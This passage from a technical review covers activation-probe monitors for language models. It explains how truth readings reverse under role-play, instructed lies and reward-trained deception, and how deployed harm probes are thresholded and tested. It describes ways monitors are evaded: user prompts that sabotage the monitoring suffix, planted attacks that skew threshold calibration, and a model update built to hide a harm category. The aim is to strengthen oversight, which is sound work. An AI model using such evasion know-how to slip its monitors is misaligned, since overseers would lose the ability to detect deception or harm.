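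Documents that contradict what a model has learned have an especially large effect. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked four models to support or refute statements, with and without a relevant document. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before the false response from the activation before the true one, then measured the angle between the vectors obtained with and without the document. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, contradictory documents rotated the vector by 18° to 22° more than random text of the same length did. Documents that agreed with the model's knowledge rotated it by between 7.5° less and 2.5° more than the random text.

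It is less clear that the rotating vector represents truth. Changing a statement's label from true to false would reverse both of its vectors, so the angle between them would stay the same even if every truth label were wrong. The angle therefore compares supporting a statement with refuting it.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A conversation can change what a model represents as well as shift a probe's reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They put each answer, "Yes" and "No", into the assistant's turn and read the activation at that word. The two answers were correct equally often, so the word alone did not reveal the label.

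The first probe was trained only on questions with no preceding text. It failed when the questions followed an "opposite day" prompt with two examples of wrong answers, scoring false answers above true ones. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which one was true. To rule this out, a second probe was trained on the same questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to find a direction that worked in both cases.

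They then measured how well this direction separated the correct answer $a_i^+$ to each question $q_i$ from the incorrect one $a_i^-$:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[s(q_i,a_i^+)-s(q_i,a_i^-)\big]$$

A shift common to all scores cancels out, so a negative margin indicates a reversal.

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published discussion of whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. In both cases, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

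| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is more persuasive, because people can dispute the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" The general questions may have stayed stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues used performance on those questions in the test conversations to help choose the layer. But the pattern was similar in the other layers where the probe worked.

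Further tests suggest that the role matters more than the topic or the length of the conversation:

- When Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, the readings reversed much as they had in the replay.
- When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed.
- A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.

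A fact-checking monitor would need readings that stay close to real-world truth, as they did for the sun story. In the chakras conversation, false answers looked true just as the model began giving them, which would make the readings unreliable for this purpose.

Training on the opposite-day prompt may have failed to prevent this reversal because the prompt separates what is true from what the speaker says, but not from what the speaker believes. On opposite day, the speaker gives wrong answers but still knows the right ones. A probe for what the speaker would sincerely claim could therefore pass in both training conditions, then reverse when the speaker believed in chakras. Training examples with characters who hold false beliefs would help test this explanation.

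The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Larger models may adapt more easily to a role, or the small model may have followed the conversations less well.

The effect of steering could also reverse. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token before the answer, that predicted whether "yes" was correct. Adding it to the activations made Gemma more likely to say "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "yes" less likely for questions about chakras. For questions about consciousness, its effect was similar with and without the conversation. The experiment shows that an intervention tested on short prompts may work differently later in a conversation. It does not show that the reversed readings caused Gemma's answers, because the readings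 used a different direction.

### Roles that barely change the reading

Not every role reverses a truth reading. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the roles of 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin. They compared false statements that the person would have believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

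An initial test checked whether the chat format itself ruined the reading. At layer 56, a probe trained on plain statements ranked statements in chat markup with an AUROC of 0.92. At layers 24 to 30, it did no better than chance, so an experiment at those layers could not have distinguished a failure caused by the format from an effect of the role.

When a system prompt assigned a persona, the model adopted it in every identity test, but the truth readings changed little. In all 15 roles, statements the person would have believed scored slightly better relative to the others, but they did not reach the level of true statements. Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers raised the score of these statements by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When someone expressed doubt, the fine-tuned model defended these beliefs only 14% of the time.

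Deeper training had larger effects. A method that taught the model a character's whole outlook raised the score by 0.12. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it harmful in many other contexts, raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. A monitor may therefore need to be tested again after fine-tuning, even if the prompts stay the same.

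The Darwin role barely changed the readings, while the chakras role reversed them, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Sturgeon and colleagues put statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the assistant's "yes" or "no". But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they scored statements in the assistant's turn, so whose turn was read probably does not explain the difference alone. The studies also used different models, probes and kinds of role-play. Results from other personas are mixed too. Many earlier probes failed on the anti-factual role-play data of von Klinski and colleagues.

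### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

An instruction to lie creates a simpler version of the ambiguity. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or incorrectly. When told to answer incorrectly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true answer for only 10% of simple affirmative statements. Probes trained separately under each instruction could predict the answer the model was supposed to give.

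Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps its information about the facts. When the model is instructed to lie, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so each can be worked out from the other. The information is therefore certainly recoverable, but a probe trained only under that instruction cannot show whether the activations represent the truth, the prescribed answer or both.

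*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity with a controlled game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on allies, where the model is expected to comply honestly. The two labels are identical in those rows, so training a probe on the prescribed answer would give exactly the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the labels are opposites. Exchanging positives and negatives turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so for this one probe

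$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}}=1$$

An AUROC of 0.01 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.99 for the prescribed answer. A probe that had learned the prescribed answer would give this result even if the truth remained fully readable, so the result does not show that information about the truth was hidden or lost.

To test whether the truth was still readable, Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it lied to rivals every time. The prompt assigned a new pair of letters to 0 and 1 on each trial, so a probe could not predict the answer just by recognising a letter. In the final layer, a probe trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

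This second probe could not have computed the true bit from the prescribed answer and the user's identity, because no weighted sum of those two features can express the rule that relates them. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival. But the probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

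Aliasing makes a probe's meaning uncertain, but it does not determine which meaning the probe will have. Two other reward-trained models learned to give every rival the same answer, regardless of the true bit. Probes trained only on ally examples from these models still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth with rivals. Even in the models where the probe reversed, it often ranked the truth perfectly in earlier layers, but someone with only ally examples could not tell which layers those were.

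### Frozen, refitted and mixed-context probes

Jayabahu also compared frozen probes with refitted ones. In the Llama comparison, "refitted" has a narrower meaning than before, because Jayabahu trained the new probe only on ally prompts with the new wording and then tested it on rival prompts. The probe could therefore switch from one label to the other without losing accuracy on its training data.

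| Model and test | Probe | Trained on | AUROC for truth with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, reward-trained, stated bit | Fitted on this task | Allies | 0.006 |
| Gemma, reward-trained, stated bit | Fitted on this task | Allies and rivals | 1.000 |
| Llama, new wording of the instruction to lie | Refitted on the new wording | Allies | 0.080 |
| Llama, same new wording | Frozen from another wording | Allies | 0.986 |
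| Gemma, bit the model must infer | Frozen from the stated-bit task | Allies and rivals | As low as 0.282 |
| Gemma, bit the model must infer | Refitted on the inferred-bit task | Allies and rivals | 1.000 by layer 24 |

In the Llama comparison, both probes scored perfectly on held-out ally prompts, but one ranked rivals almost backwards. Across 14 wordings, refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, but a researcher who saw only the refitted scores might have concluded that some wordings made the model hide the truth.

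The last two rows show that freezing a probe is not always better. In those rows, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, and the direction from the stated-bit task failed even though it came from both ally and rival contexts. It may have depended on a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a related comparison, a mixed-context probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but its accuracy on an inferred bit was at chance through layer 16 and improved only in later layers.

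The mixed-context direction read the truth perfectly in the reward-trained Gemma model, but adding it to the model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. The game, with its single-letter answers, is much simpler than most deception. Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance cannot by itself show that a model no longer represents the truth, not that aliasing caused the failures in earlier deception studies.

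### What a fixed wrapper can repair

A wrapper can remove a mismatch in reading position, as the key phrase did for longer conversations. But the probes for the secret-bit game already used a fixed position, and the ally-only probe still reversed, even though the ally and rival prompts differed by one word and ended the same way. The chakras reversal also appeared at the answer to a question asked after the conversation.

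The wording of the wrapper might help more than its position. A model could compute different judgements for "Is this true in the real world, whatever the story says?" and "Does this agree with the document?" The closest evidence is an exchange that Lampinen and colleagues added after the chakras conversation. The user told the model that it was being evaluated and asked it to review its replies, and the model's next message criticised them. The readings moved back towards the correct answers but did not fully recover, and the separation on general questions became weaker. The criticism also identified some of the model's errors, so it gave more help than a question alone would.

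If every wrapped example comes from an honest conversation, truth and the prescribed answer can't be told apart, even when the question is well worded. As with the compliance confound, the training data need examples where the two conflict, along with irrelevant premises that should not change the reading. If the monitor will be used on documents or role-play, the data also need source texts and characters that contradict the facts.

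Such examples may be hard to obtain for the most important case, a model that has learned to deceive and hasn't been caught. Researchers can use instructed lies instead, such as those from the opposite-day prompt, but the probe trained on that prompt still reversed after the chakras conversation.

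## Using a fixed wrapper in a deployed monitor

The operator of a public chat model can add the same suffix to every conversation but has little control over what comes before it. One user might ask where Paris is, while another pastes in a 50-page lease in French and asks a question in English that makes the model search the web. The operator can end both conversations with "Did you respond truthfully?" and read the activations at the same token, but the probe has to work on both.

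### What the operator controls

| The operator chooses | The input brings |
|---|---|
| Wording of the suffix | Length of the conversation |
| Chat markup around the suffix | Language, spelling and punctuation |
| Layer and token the probe reads | Layout, such as tables, lists or code |
| Training examples | Number of turns and any role-play |
| Alarm threshold | Results from searches, files and other tools |

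Operators can have more or less control over the text they probe. A company that sells access to its model usually lets customers write the system prompt, so it doesn't control what role the model plays. An operator could take more control, for example by converting every conversation to plain text before probing it, as Tillman and Mossing did. But the model then has to process the converted conversation separately, and the probe reads activations that weren't used to generate the answer the user received.

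Keeping the earlier text fixed does not cancel the effects of the text that follows. The suffix's tokens stay the same, but their activations vary with the conversation because they attend to all of it.

### Does a fixed suffix make a probe reliable?

The case for a fixed suffix depends on four claims:

1. Differences near the reading position cause many of a probe's errors.
2. A suffix removes those differences.
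3. The activations at the end of the suffix still contain what the probe needs.
4. A probe that works on familiar inputs with the suffix will also work on unfamiliar ones.

A probe that reads the end of a message is sensitive to whatever the user typed last. David and colleagues found that hitting a neighbouring key by mistake rotates the activation at that token by 43° to 56° on average, but less than 15% of the change remains about ten tokens later. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the end-of-turn activation by 26°, compared with an average angle of 35° between two different prompts. About three small slips per message, mostly near the end, cut a malicious-prompt probe's recall from 97.4% to 85.4% at 1% false positives. Other errors don't depend on where the probe reads, such as those a probe makes because it has learned compliance instead of truth.

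A suffix reduces the damage from slips near the end of a message. When David and colleagues read the activation at the end of a short suffix, the same slips lowered recall by 0.6 percentage points instead of 12. Training the original probe on messages with typos helped less, leaving a loss of 3.7 points. Typos throughout the message are a different problem because they also affect the text that the suffix attends to. With a typo in every second word, the ordinary last-token probe lost 6.9 points.

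It is less certain that the suffix's activations contain what the probe needs. In the conversations that Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested, only a little small talk separated the lie from the key phrase. In a very long input, one relevant sentence competes with far more text for the model's attention. Models trained to lie are another weak point, as the results for the "Did you lie?" probe showed. A user can also try to interfere with the suffix, for example by telling the model to treat any later question about the message as a joke. The operator can keep the suffix secret and include such attempts in the training data, but would still need people to try to defeat the monitor.

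The claim about unfamiliar inputs is the weakest of the four. A suffix can raise average recall and still fail on a particular kind of attack. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, naming the real classes cut Qwen's recall on Mosscap from 14.9% to 0.5% at 1% false positives. The study used chat-style benchmarks and did not test multi-turn conversations, tool output or heavy formatting. A suffix often helps and adds little computation, so it is worth trying, but the operator still has to test it on the formats the monitor will receive.

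### Adding the suffix without changing the answer

Adding the question to the conversation could change the model's answer to the user. To avoid this, the operator can run the suffix on a copy of the model's cached computation.

While a model processes text, each attention block computes two vectors for every token, called a key and a value. To process a later token, the block compares it with the earlier keys, which gives each earlier token a weight, and then adds up the values using those weights. Serving software stores the keys and values in a cache so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for every new word. A suffix comes last, so it cannot change anything already in the cache. The monitor can therefore work as follows:

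1. The model processes the user's message as usual and fills the cache.
2. The software starts a separate branch from that cache.
3. The model processes the suffix on the branch, and the probe reads the activation at the last token.
4. The software discards the suffix's keys and values, and the model answers the user from the original cache.

The user receives the same answer as they would without the monitor. A lie probe can use the same method, but its branch starts after the model's reply. The branch keeps the monitoring question out of the user's conversation, but it doesn't remove the concern that such a question might change how the model behaves.

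The saving comes from not processing the conversation twice. The table compares the extra work for a 15,000-token conversation, using the 29-token suffix from *Prompted to Discriminate*. The last two rows follow the procedures of Tillman and Mossing.

| Method | Extra work for one concept | Extra work for five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unwrapped linear probe | One weighted sum | Five weighted sums |
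| Suffix on the cached conversation | 29 tokens | 145 tokens |
| Suffix on a reformatted conversation | About 15,000 tokens | About 15,100 tokens |
| Question before and after a reformatted conversation | About 15,000 tokens | About 75,000 tokens |

The cached suffix adds about 0.2% to the number of tokens the model processes. It also uses about 3.8 megabytes of memory in Llama-3.1-8B, because each of its 29 tokens takes up 128 kilobytes of cache at 16-bit precision. An unwrapped linear probe needs far less computation, only 4,096 multiplications, while every suffix token has to pass through a model with 8 billion parameters. Both need little computation compared with generating a long answer.

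*SPORK* (2026), a study of how to speed up AI agents, measured how long a similar branch takes to start. With about 15,000 tokens of context on Qwen3-32B, starting from the cache took about 0.05 seconds, while processing the context again took about 1.3 seconds. Neither figure includes the time to process the tokens the branch adds. When the branch started at the same time as the main request, the two competed for the processor, so *SPORK* delays the branch until the model has produced its first token. A monitor that has to block harmful requests would need to hold back that token until the probe had finished.

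These savings are possible only for a suffix. With a question placed before the conversation, the model has to process all of it again.

### Long and multi-turn inputs in the Gemini study

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on the kinds of input that most suffix experiments leave out. The Google DeepMind team trained the probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They added no question to the inputs, so the results show how incoming formats affect a monitor without a wrapper. The findings informed the probes that Google later deployed in Gemini.

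The long inputs combined a short request with public code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The multi-turn attacks began innocently and became harmful over several messages. Except where noted in the table, Kramár and colleagues trained the probes without long inputs. For comparison, they also prompted Gemini models to classify each input.

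| Method | Short harmless inputs flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
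| Attention probe with a ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, asked directly | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% |

Averaging token scores fails on long inputs because harmless tokens far outnumber those in the attack. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A 200-token input then averages 2, but a 900,000-token input averages −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 average of an input with no attack. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but here that was not enough to prevent the problem.

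Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but gives a long input more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each of 900,000 positions had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, 59% of harmless inputs of that length would be flagged. The linear probe that used the peak of a moving average caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs. It missed few multi-turn attacks, but this isn't useful because it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

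The design that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two approaches. A small neural network processes each activation, and the probe gives token $j$ a score $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$. It then takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

A short attack can fill a whole window no matter how long the input is. Averaging within the window also makes a single stray token less likely to trigger an alarm. This probe missed 3% of long attacks even though it was trained on no long inputs. An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs missed 1.3%, but its training was 22 times as expensive.

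The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks. The training data may be partly responsible, since it included 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones. The probe also flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations, but that figure is imprecise because the test appears to have used only 61 conversations: all its published rates are multiples of 1/61. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them.

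A fixed suffix might help with long inputs, because the model could find a harmful request anywhere in the text and carry that information forward to the suffix. But the model may fail to do this. In the last row of the table, Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, even with explicit instructions to look for them. Flash did much better, so the result depends on the model. This evidence is also indirect, because the instructions came before the input and Kramár and colleagues used the models' written answers, not their activations.

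An operator can combine a suffix with a probe that reads every token. *Prompted to Discriminate* tested this combination on shorter inputs, and suffixes improved the average AUROC in 22 of 24 combinations of model, layer and multi-token probe. For long inputs, a windowed probe is the safer starting point because, unlike the suffix, it has been shown to work on them.

### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

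Harmful messages are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 out of a million messages are harmful, a monitor with 85% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 85 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

Kramár and colleagues built this imbalance into their thresholds. For each probe, they chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of short inputs:

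$$\text{weighted error}=\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on input type $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight, which is 50 for false alarms on ordinary inputs and 5 for missed attacks. In the final test, they used a weight of 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, where they considered occasional mistakes acceptable.

The choice of weights has a large effect on both error rates. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The windowed probe then flagged 0.2% of short harmless inputs instead of 0.7%, but it missed 39% of multi-turn attacks instead of 26%. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule that set the threshold.

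A second monitor can handle the uncertain cases. In a cascade, the probe clears inputs that score below a low threshold, flags those above a high one, and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade could have a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone while sending it fewer than 10% of inputs, although the error bars were wide. But a cascade misses any attack that the probe scores below the low threshold, so the probe still has to work on every format.

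### Setting a threshold that holds in use

Many experiments avoid threshold problems in ways that a live monitor cannot. One way is to subtract each format's average activation, which isn't available for a single live conversation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, who used this method, suggest finding a way to infer the right average or training a separate offset for each format.

Subtracting the average of recent traffic works as a substitute only if the traffic has the same mix of labels as the training data. In the earlier worked example, true statements scored +2 on average and false ones −2, with a standard deviation of 1. A balanced dataset therefore has an average of 0. If 99% of live statements are true, the average is 1.96, and subtracting it lowers the average score of true statements to 0.04. At a threshold of 0, the probe would classify 48% of true statements as false.

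A more practical option is to set separate thresholds for formats that software can recognise, such as short and long inputs or different languages. Each threshold needs enough harmless examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives the minimum. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless examples. The true false-positive rate is above the target $\alpha$ only if none of the examples came from the top $\alpha$ of harmless scores, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that risk at or below $\delta$, the operator needs

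$$(1-\alpha)^m\le\delta$$

With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, $m$ must be at least 59. A 1% false-positive rate at the same confidence requires at least 299. Messages from one conversation are not independent, so 299 messages from a few long conversations would not be enough. The calculation does not bound recall, and it applies only if live inputs resemble the examples.

The threshold must also be set from the same kind of score that the monitor compares with it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. The probe averaged its scores over each reply, but the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all harmless replies. *Did you lie?* reports that setting the threshold from whole-reply scores cut recall on the role-playing test to 73.2%.

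The two methods can differ because pooling gives long replies more influence. For example, if 98 harmless replies of 200 tokens score close to 0 and two harmless replies of 5 tokens score 3, the short replies contribute only 10 of the 19,610 tokens. The 99th percentile of token scores, and therefore the threshold, stays near 0. But the short replies make up 2% of all replies, so the monitor's false-positive rate is at least 2% instead of the intended 1%. Raising the threshold to correct this lowers recall.

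AUROC would not have revealed this mistake, and it can also understate a real loss of detection. The typos that reduced recall by 12 points lowered AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.9925. David and colleagues found that adjusting the threshold could not fully restore performance, because the typos had lowered the scores of malicious messages in particular.

### When the model or the traffic changes

A threshold can stop working even if the inputs stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. They made 18 comparisons using 16 public model updates.

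The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The two groups differed both in the kind of update and in how the model received the prompt, so the results don't show which difference mattered. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service with a million harmless messages a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of about 10,000. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

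Shire and Kim corrected the false-positive rate without new labels by running stored or fresh harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. In the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

The prompts used to set the threshold must be reliably harmless. With 1,000 prompts, a threshold that flags 1% of them sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten planted attacks can raise it above almost all the other scores. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the monitor with the reset threshold caught no more than 1.7% of harmful prompts. An operator who sets the threshold from live traffic should have someone check the highest-scoring messages before treating them as harmless.

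Traffic also changes from week to week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested monitors that look for customers trying to copy a model by sending it many queries. With thresholds set on early weeks to give a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitors raised alarms on 12% of later harmless weeks. Those monitors analysed patterns across users, not activations, so a probe's threshold may drift less. The paper recommends setting thresholds using whole weeks of past traffic, because shuffling individual accounts or queries removes the patterns that cause false alarms. Sampling several whole weeks would also show a probe's operator how much the alarm rate normally varies.

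### An acceptance test

An operator can use the following test to decide whether a wrapped probe is ready for use:

1. List the formats the monitor will meet, and leave some of them out of training. The list should include long documents, several languages, multi-turn conversations, tool output, code, tables, role-play and messages with typos. Put the same harmful and harmless content into each format where possible. In long inputs, place it at the start, in the middle and at the end.

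2. Train one probe without a suffix, one with a neutral suffix and one with a suffix that names the concept, using the same examples for all three. A request to read the message carefully can serve as the neutral suffix. If naming the concept gives no improvement over that request, a single neutral suffix can serve several monitors. Record the model's own answer too if the suffix asks a yes-or-no question, since a trained probe may not improve on it.

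3. Set each threshold on live harmless traffic from several whole weeks, after checking the highest-scoring examples. Use the same unit as the alarm. If the monitor will flag conversations, set the threshold on conversation scores.

4. Decide in advance what recall and false-positive rate each format must reach. A monitor that blocks answers needs fewer false alarms than one that sends conversations to a reviewer.

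5. Report both figures for every format at the chosen threshold, with the number of examples. Among 1,000 harmless inputs, a true 1% rate usually produces between 4 and 16 alarms, so 30 would be a clear failure. With only 100 inputs, the test can't reliably distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

6. Fix or exclude any format that fails. It may need more training examples, a separate threshold or review by a language model. Test the repair on new examples, because the original ones have now influenced the design.

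7. Run the monitor on new live traffic without acting on its alarms. If the alarm rate differs from the one in step 3 by more than the normal weekly variation, the threshold isn't ready.

8. Repeat the test after every change to the model, system prompt, chat template or suffix. Resetting the threshold on harmless traffic restores only the false-positive rate, so the test also needs labelled harmful examples from every category. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled a model update and used it to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of the three categories they tried, the attack succeeded in three of five runs without triggering checks on AUROC or on harmless prompts. Labelled harmful examples from all three categories exposed it each time.
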